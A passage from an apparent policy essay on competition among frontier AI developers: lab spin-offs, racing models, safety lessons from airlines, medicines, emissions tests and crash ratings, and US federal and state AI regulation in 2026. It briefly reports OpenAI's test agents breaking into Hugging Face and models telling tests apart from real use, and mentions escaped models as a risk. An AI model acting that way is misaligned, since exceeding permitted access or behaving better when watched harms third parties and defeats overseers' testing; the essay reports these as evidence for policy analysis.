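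Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. He said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. But the next month he founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no products before superintelligence so that it would face no short-term commercial pressure. It planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", according to Computing's *Ilya Sutskever forms new AI startup to pursue 'safe superintelligence'*. Daniel Gross, a co-founder and its chief executive, went to Meta in 2025. In 2026 the company made a deal with Nvidia that both say will increase Safe Superintelligence's computing power tenfold (The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*). In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary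 language model* reported that the company had raised $7 billion and suggested that its first product might be close.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the least sign of leaving over safety. She said in 2024 that she wanted time to explore on her own. In February 2025 she presented her company, Thinking Machines, whose stated mission was to make AI "more widely understood, customizable, and generally capable" (Goldman, 2025). Its technology chief, Barret Zoph, had also come from OpenAI (Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025)) and was among the key employees who returned there in January 2026. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, took those departures as a sign of how cutthroat the contest for talent had become. By August, four co-founders had left within a year.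 One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July with open weights, and admitted that the model is "not the strongest model available today" (Fortune, 2026).

Companies also split off for reasons that have little to do with safety. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers left to start Discovery Loop. The founder of Zeki told Nolan that research-minded staff were setting up their own companies and taking friends with them.

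### Racers or restraints

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 57% if the third almost stops its capability research. Even a very cautious newcomer would therefore make catastrophe slightly more likely. But Anthropic's founders were counting on other companies to copy them, and the model leaves out this effect because it fixes how much each company spends on safety research.

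Amodei led the GPT-3 project, and if he and his group had stayed, OpenAI might have been further ahead of everyone else. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With invented numbers, a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.8. If a bitter split halves the lead and doubles the enmity, safety falls to 0.2. A quarrel between founders plausibly has both effects. The argument that the split may have reduced safety is weaker if OpenAI's leaders would have been careless even without a close rival, as Amodei apparently thought.

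Anthropic is clearly another competitor in the race. It has probably also led to some restraint, since OpenAI and Google published safety policies after it did, but nobody can say how much of that would have happened anyway. In the same interview, Amodei says it doesn't help if three companies out of five are safe and the other two aren't.

Safe Superintelligence has put little commercial pressure on competitors because it has had nothing to sell. Its secrecy could still alarm them, because they can't tell how much progress it has made. Thinking Machines has so far been a minor competitor. It shares its knowledge by releasing open weights, and its founders' return to OpenAI has partly reversed the split.

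### The company left behind

The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so it loses its best critics. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous release, and 15 of them leave to found a more careful company. The share of objectors falls from 30% to 18%. The industry has as many cautious people as before, but the 15 who left can no longer object from inside the more dangerous company.

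OpenAI seems to have become less cautious when safety researchers left. Sutskever and Jan Leike led its team on controlling superintelligent AI, and both left in May 2024, Leike for Anthropic. OpenAI then dissolved the team, one of its most prominent safety groups, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. But Leike said he left because safety had taken second place to products, so the departures may have been as much a result of OpenAI's declining caution as a cause of it.

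Researchers don't always use their freedom to leave to push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within days. The board had said that Altman wasn't candid with it and had not cited safety as a reason, but the employees' threat still defeated the only body that had the power to overrule him.

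After all these departures, 350 people at OpenAI still signed "Pacing the Frontier", including its chief scientist and its head of safety. They made up 3.3% of OpenAI's employees, compared with 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers and reprinted by thezvi. The difference suggests that cautious people have gathered at Anthropic, though signing must also have been easier there after the chief executive signed.

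## What aviation, medicines and cars show about competition and safety

Many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worry that competition will push AI developers to go faster than is safe. Airlines, drug companies and carmakers have faced similar pressure for decades, and researchers have data on the results. Competition did serious damage in some cases and improved safety in others, so it is useful to compare the conditions in each industry with those in AI.

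### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled American air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress then let airlines compete freely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept regulating safety, so the change is close to a test of how competition affects safety when the safety regulator stays the same. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the critic Paul Stephen Dempsey, who claimed in 1990 that intense price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

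Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no increase in accident risk after deregulation. Other things being equal, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year, or 87% over the whole period. Better aircraft may have hidden a small harmful effect of deregulation, and the data cover only eight years of free competition.

Rose mainly asked whether airlines have more accidents when they make less money, which matters because competition squeezes profits. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of a crash couldn't distort the profit figure. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the accident rate was 7.4% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when she compared each airline only with its own average, so it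 is unlikely to exist only because well-managed airlines are both safer and more profitable.

Among the smaller airlines in the sample, the same increase in margin was associated with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Among the largest, there was no clear association, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely. All these estimates are imprecise because accidents are so rare. The average airline had a fatal accident about once in six years, and the main result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rose also measured profit rather than competition, and an airline can lose money for other reasons, such as a recession.

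A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated relationship between profits and safety. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. If that is right, airlines are most at risk when they are just short of a target and a small saving could help them reach it, rather than when they are close to bankruptcy.

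Airlines rarely advertise their safety. Savage argues that they would profit from offering different levels of it, but that market failures lead mainstream airlines to offer similar levels. Passengers can't learn from experience which airlines are safer. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, someone who took 1,000 flights had about a 0.3% chance of being in an accident. On an airline twice as dangerous, the chance would have been about 0.6%, so nearly every such passenger on either airline would never have been in an accident.

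### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The following July, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Within weeks, Boeing gave up the idea of designing a new aircraft and launched the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had promised airlines that their pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training, and it left the software out of the pilots' manuals. False sensor readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

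In a September 2020 report, a House committee's Democratic staff blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on pressure to compete with Airbus, along with Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its secrecy, and weak oversight by the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that an unmodified MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying until after the second.

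A single case can't show how much rivalry contributed to the accidents and how much bad engineering did. Airbus faced the same competition, and its new A320 had no comparable disaster. The case is better evidence about regulators, because the FAA's power to ground aircraft did little good while the agency relied on Boeing's judgment. The accidents eventually cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and American airlines couldn't fly the MAX for 20 months. Boeing's managers would surely have paid for a second sensor if they had expected those losses, but they evidently didn't expect them.

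### Medicines and approval before sale

In 1937 the American company S. E. Massengill sold a liquid antibacterial medicine made with diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Officials could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

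Even then, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The sedative thalidomide reached the agency in 1960, and a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept objecting that the evidence was incomplete. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

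Drug companies still race to be first, but skipping trials no longer gets them to market sooner, because the FDA requires trial results before it approves a drug. A regulator that rejects enough badly tested products removes the reward for being the only company to cut back on safety, much as the threat of sabotage did in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

The regulator then faces pressure to work faster. A 1992 law required the FDA to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, and Congress later shortened the limit to ten months, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001 (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*).

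Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether this haste did harm. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later needed a severe safety warning or came off the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original paper had put the second figure at 3%. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few classification errors can change them a lot.

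Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. They suggest that reviewers close to a deadline spend too little time on a drug's label and on plans for managing its risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant after they cleaned the data and allowed for other plausible causes. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so each side was defending its own work. Difficult drugs may also take longest to review and so reach the deadline more often.

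Even if Carpenter is right, his finding is about haste rather than competition, because the FDA has no rival. Patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner. The finding matters for AI because a government that creates an approval agency will face pressure to make it hurry. Drug companies' fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008.

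### Scientists who race to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied races among biologists to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. The biologists deposit their results in a shared database, which scores each one on objective measures of quality, such as how detailed the data are. Hill and Stein used facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of existing papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite each result.

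Hill and Stein then compared very promising projects (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th). The promising projects were 60% more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at federally funded groups whose task is to map many kinds of protein and who care less about publishing first. In those groups, the association between promise and poor quality was weaker.

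In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined a new project. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also scored 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would do before publishing.

Projects that ended up in a race were barely worse than the others, which fits badly with the claim that racing lowers quality. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the risk of a race, which this comparison measures poorly. Human proteins attract more medical interest, so they used whether a protein was human as a stand-in for that risk, and found a large effect on quality. Taken literally, though, the estimate implies that the certainty of a race would shorten a project by more than five years, when the average project lasts less than two.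 Hill and Stein caution that their data contain no such extreme comparison. The evidence that racing lowers quality is fairly good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at a total cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. More worrying for AI, the most important projects were the most rushed. This depends on scientists recognising an important project in advance and losing something if they come second. Both conditions plausibly hold for a developer training its most capable model, which is also the one that requires the most care.

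### Garages that sell a pass

Private garages in New York State test vehicle emissions at a price that the state fixes. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within a fifth of a mile and compared the pass rates of similar cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each extra competitor, a garage passed about one in every hundred cars that it would otherwise have failed.

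The effect is small and nobody watched the garages cheat, but the details point that way:

- garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours;
- competition had a stronger effect on cars whose tests were easier to fake;
- it had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages;
- garages in their first year of testing were the most lenient of all when they had competitors.

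Customers want their cars to pass, and a garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business, which can be worth over $2,000 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. In 2010 the state revoked or suspended the licences of 175 garages, about 1.5% of the number in the study.

A main weakness of this evidence is that competitors aren't randomly assigned to garages. The fixed price also matters, because garages that could compete by charging less might have less reason to cheat. Tighter standards don't necessarily help. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state lowered its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

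### Crash tests and airbags

Carmakers fought safety rules for years before they began to advertise safety. General Motors offered airbags in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. In 1983 the Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The government then ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts from the late 1980s. Chrysler responded by making driver airbags standard and advertising them, and competitors followed. Congress soon made airbags compulsory.

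Crash-test ratings let buyers compare the safety of cars. When a European testing programme began in 1997, carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did so within months. The Rover 100 got one star, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it that year. Cars were becoming safer anyway, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much the ratings contributed, but carmakers clearly redesigned cars to score well.

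Carmakers also tailored their redesigns rather narrowly to the tests. In 2012 an American institute funded by insurers introduced a test in which only the outer edge of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened that part. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had done well in the original test, and only one did equally well.

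For a long time, American safety ratings also covered only the people inside the car. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. Taller and heavier vehicles are probably part of the reason, although phones and road design may be too.

Volkswagen went further and installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In an interview for Smith's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, business professor Sunil Chopra rejects the excuse that strict rules and tough competitors left the company no choice. He thinks Volkswagen noticed that the monitoring was imperfect and set out to exploit that.

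### When competition helps and when it hurts

| Case | Can buyers see safety? | Who bears most of the harm? | Can anyone trace the harm? | Can a regulator stop the product? | What happened under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Hardly | Passengers and crew | Yes | Yes | No visible rise in accidents |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Passengers and crew | Yes, after a crash | Yes, but it relied on Boeing | Rivalry probably contributed to two crashes |
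| Medicines | Hardly | Patients | Often slowly | Yes, before sale | Companies race to complete trials |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but they want a pass | People who breathe the air | Rarely to one garage | Yes, but it seldom does | Garages became more lenient |
| Crash protection | Yes, through ratings | People in the car | Yes | Yes | Carmakers competed for better ratings |
| Protein research | Partly | Later researchers | Yes | No | Faster work of lower quality |

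Making safety visible helps only if buyers want it for themselves. Drivers who know which garages are lenient on emissions tests can take their cars there, which makes the air dirtier. Crash ratings worked because buyers ride in the cars they choose and want to be protected. Buyers of medicines and aircraft want safety but can't judge it, so they depend on a regulator that knows more than they do and doesn't just take the company's word. Protein research had no regulator, but other people could find and correct its mistakes later.

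### How frontier AI compares

Buyers of AI can judge capability much more easily than safety. Public rankings change within days of a release, while a customer learns little about how a model would behave in a rare and dangerous situation. Independent tests could make safety easier to compare, as crash ratings did for cars, but AI developers, like carmakers, would have reason to prepare for the test and neglect everything else. Models can also behave better in tests than in real use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, even if nobody intends it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

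Some customers will also want less safety. Someone whose request a model refuses is much like a driver whose car has failed inspection, and can try another provider within a minute. When xAI introduced its chatbot Grok in 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". New York's new garages behaved similarly. But Anthropic was a newcomer too, and it sold itself on caution, so new AI companies don't always compete by being lenient. Business customers in particular may pay for a model that refuses their employees' worst requests.

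Some harms from AI are easier to trace to a company than others. OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the Hugging Face break-in, but it is hard to attribute a general loss of trust in online information to one company. Developers also can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, while carmakers can recall a faulty car.

Much of the harm from AI would fall on people who neither make nor buy it. Askell and colleagues compare this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. They add that some of the harm could fall on future generations, who can't sue or switch to another company.

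American regulation of AI is also closer to that of medicines before 1938 than after 1962, because developers don't need a federal agency's approval to release a frontier model. Requiring approval before sale would still not cover models that a developer is testing, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, or models it keeps for its own research.

Drug law addresses part of this problem. Since the 1960s, American companies have had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and the agency can halt a trial. An equivalent rule for AI would cover risky training and internal use. It would be harder to enforce, because a drug trial needs doctors and patients outside the company, while an AI developer can run an experiment on its own computers without telling anyone.

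### Accidents too rare or too large to learn from

Aviation became safe partly because it has millions of flights to learn from. AI has very few comparable releases. Seventeen models took first place on Epoch's index between February 2024 and June 2026, and none caused a catastrophe. If each had carried a 16% chance of causing one, there would have been about a 5% chance that none would. If the risk had been 1% per release, that chance would have been 84%. The record is therefore evidence against very large risks, but it is hardly enough to distinguish a 1% risk from no risk.

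These industries also improved after disasters, but people were still able to respond to them. The deaths of 1937 led to a new drug law, and the two MAX crashes led to a redesigned aircraft. A similar AI accident might have the same effect. But if the first unmistakable failure is a catastrophe on the scale that many AI researchers fear, a better law afterwards won't be much use. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that customers can wait to see how often a system fails only if its failures are neither catastrophic nor irreversible.

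Studying near misses is a partial solution. In the early 1980s, American airlines in Rose's data reported about 87 incidents per million departures and had about three accidents, so there were nearly 30 times as many incidents to study. But incident counts are less reliable, because somebody has to report each incident. International flights appeared to have only 1% to 5% as many incidents as similar domestic flights, and Rose suspects that many went unreported. She also points out that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. Likewise, an AI developer that publishes its failures can look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't, unless the law requires both to report and somebody checks that they do.

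## Whether national law can end a race among companies

A government can require every competing company to report its failures and to slow down. Nobody has that power over countries, which is the clearest difference between a race among companies and a race among countries. But a government has to choose to use the power, and by December 2026 the US Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI.

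### How a common rule changes the race

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, along with the customers and staff who follow the leader. If a law slows all the companies equally, their order stays the same and each loses only what the delay itself takes away. In the three-company race that Gan modelled, a month's delay lowers a company's expected value by 2.75% if it waits alone and by 0.25% if all three wait.

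A legal limit on capability research can help without nearly stopping it. In the model, the three racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts its share to 5%, the chance falls only to 65%, because its rivals still use 44% of theirs. If a law holds all three to 5%, the chance falls to 40%. A looser limit of 10% lowers it to 52% if it applies to all three companies, and to 68% if only one company adopts it.

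Anthropic's conduct fits this reasoning. It now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help build later models. Its chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait much longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants from Congress. A company that feared losing its position might well choose a short wait for itself and ask for a long one for everybody. But Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, so 14 days may be a first try.

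The length of the wait matters more as AI gets better at research. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of work at the present pace, and the newly trained model could do the remaining work faster once the wait is over. A longer wait would leave less work for the new model to speed up, so the next model would arrive later.

| Research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
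| Twice as fast | 90 days | 97 days | 135 days |
| Ten times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait keeps the next model at least 90 days away, however fast the new one is. Safety research would be exempt, so somebody would have to tell it apart from capability research, even though the two often use the same methods.

### What a rule needs in order to work

A law can remove the cost of restraint only if it meets five requirements.

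1. It covers every serious competitor. Many proposals set heavier duties for companies with AI revenue above $500 million. Safe Superintelligence, which has had nothing to sell, could race straight to superintelligence without reaching that figure.
2. It sets a limit that someone can measure. Officials can count computing power or days. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.
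3. Inspectors can see inside the company. A common rule makes a secret breach tempting, because everyone else is going slowly.
4. Breaking the rule costs more than it gains.
5. The regulator understands the technology well enough to notice a breach and to know which precautions help.

The fourth requirement is hard to meet. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes at its August 2026 revenue. European fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or roughly $2 billion for Anthropic. Even a fine that large wouldn't deter a company that expected a breach to raise its chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the company thought it had a 50% chance of escaping detection, an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points would be enough to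 make the breach worthwhile.

An order to stop training or withdraw a model should deter better than a fine, because it takes away the lead that the company broke the rule to get. Criminal penalties should too, because managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

### The rules that exist

The table compares the main rules and one influential proposal with these requirements.

| | Who has to comply | What it governs | Penalty | Does it limit speed? |
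|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Developers that supply the EU market, with stricter duties above about 10²⁵ training operations | Disclosure; for the strongest models also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; officials can also restrict or withdraw a model | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
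| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Developers that choose to apply | Certification by private bodies that the state approves | Loss of the certificate | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None | No |

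Illinois's legislature also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft that soon followed.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely let each company write its own safety plan and then require the company to follow it, so a company can comply while committing to little. But rivals learn more from a published plan that a court can enforce than from a promise. This helps if the companies are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

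SB 813 would have brought in outsiders to check AI developers. Its 2025 version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm, so the outside check would have replaced part of the liability that makes companies careful. Amodei rejects that exchange in his proposal, which would leave companies open to lawsuits.

The White House accord is the only rule in the table that the leading American developers all accepted at once. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish the audits. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later, but Gan points out that such a law would still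 leave each company to choose its own speed.

Governments have so far mostly regulated what companies disclose and how they manage risk. The EU comes closest to controlling the pace of development, because a developer that has to test a model and reduce its risks may need more time before release. This helps because it slows a careless company more than a careful one, but companies can still compete to finish the same tests sooner.

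### Washington against the states

States have partly filled the gap Congress has left in AI law, and parts of the federal government have tried to stop them for much of the time since 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December, Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

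The administration has had some success without a vote in Congress. In February 2026, a White House office told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado rewrote its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

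In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly displace laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main attempts to override state laws is a statute. Those laws therefore stand unless a court or Congress displaces them, but the threat of a lawsuit alone can make a legislature back down.

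Trump strongly opposes slowing frontier AI development or any binding AI regulation, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He also opposes letting states regulate AI. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. American drug companies have needed that kind of approval since 1962.

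Some of the companies have asked for more regulation than the president wants. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Amodei's November proposal is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Bills in Congress before the election

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating frontier developers in several areas for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the limits on state regulation. One of them, who wrote the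 Utah bill, later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would require model documentation, risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The House sent it to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

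The FRONTIER Act would also let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would also carry criminal penalties, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). In the earlier example, leading was worth an extra $100 million a week to a company. The maximum fine for one violation would be $70 million a week, so the company could pay it and still gain $30 million a week. The criminal penalties may therefore matter more than the fine.

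Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with bills that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban artificial superintelligence. Nobody could train or modify a system above 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The bills would meet several of the five requirements better than any rule in force, since they would cover nearly everyone near the frontier and penalise individuals. Both were still in committee late in the year.

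### What has changed since October

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, so states may act before Congress.

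On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI models. These requirements would make a later speed limit easier to enforce, but the new version doesn't set one.

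The same day, three other representatives outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It too would set a minimum for states to build on. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, complained that "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

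Anthropic has proposed two rather different ideas of what the law should do. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company had privately shared with members of Congress by early November. The draft would let only the Department of Commerce stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge. The department would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The draft would also override some state laws.

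Amodei's essay of 30 November asked for broader powers. Under its proposals, regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, and states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also notes that Amodei opposes broad federal override of state rules. A company can support strong regulation in public while drafting something weaker, but this draft was early, and Anthropic may have changed its mind.

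The president could veto any of these bills. Even with every Senate Democrat in favor, a bill would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours thinks this would be difficult without weakening the rules until they were of little use, though a majority could attach smaller measures to bills that Congress has to pass. Public opinion is unlikely to be the obstacle, because about four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. A binding limit on the speed of development before 2029 therefore seems to depend on Trump changing his mind or on many Republicans in Congress breaking with him.

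### Leaving for somewhere with weaker rules

Companies can move or threaten to move. At a debate in December 2026, the head of a technology trade group warned that conflicting state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was mainly worried about small businesses.

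A company can't escape a law that applies wherever it sells by moving its headquarters. European rules, for example, cover American developers that sell in Europe. A developer could stop serving Utah and lose about 1% of the American population, but none is likely to abandon the whole country. The threat to leave therefore has some force against a state, particularly a small one, and much less against Congress. In Utah and Colorado, pressure from Washington and the courts has so far been more visible than any departure.

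Rules on training and internal use are easier to avoid, because no customer is involved. A company could build a data centre in a permissive country and train its models there, though this would take time and many advanced chips, whose export the United States controls. Congress could also forbid the sale of any model trained in breach of American standards, wherever the training took place. Such a ban would still constrain companies that need American customers, but it wouldn't stop a company from secretly developing a model it never meant to sell.

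### Rules that suit the companies already ahead

Some critics suspect that the leading developers want regulation to keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" will let them write the rules and exclude newcomers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests.

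Compliance costs do weigh more on smaller companies. If audits and reports cost $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but 10% of the revenue of a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. The thresholds answer part of the objection, since a start-up below them pays nothing. But a company close to a threshold has a reason to stay below it, and this is the kind of company that might challenge the leaders.

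Fewer challengers could make the race safer. In Gan's model, and in the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies put more into speed when there are more of them. But with fewer challengers, customers would probably pay higher prices, and a few companies would have more power. A bigger danger is that the leaders could use their influence to get a weak rule that would protect their position without slowing them down.

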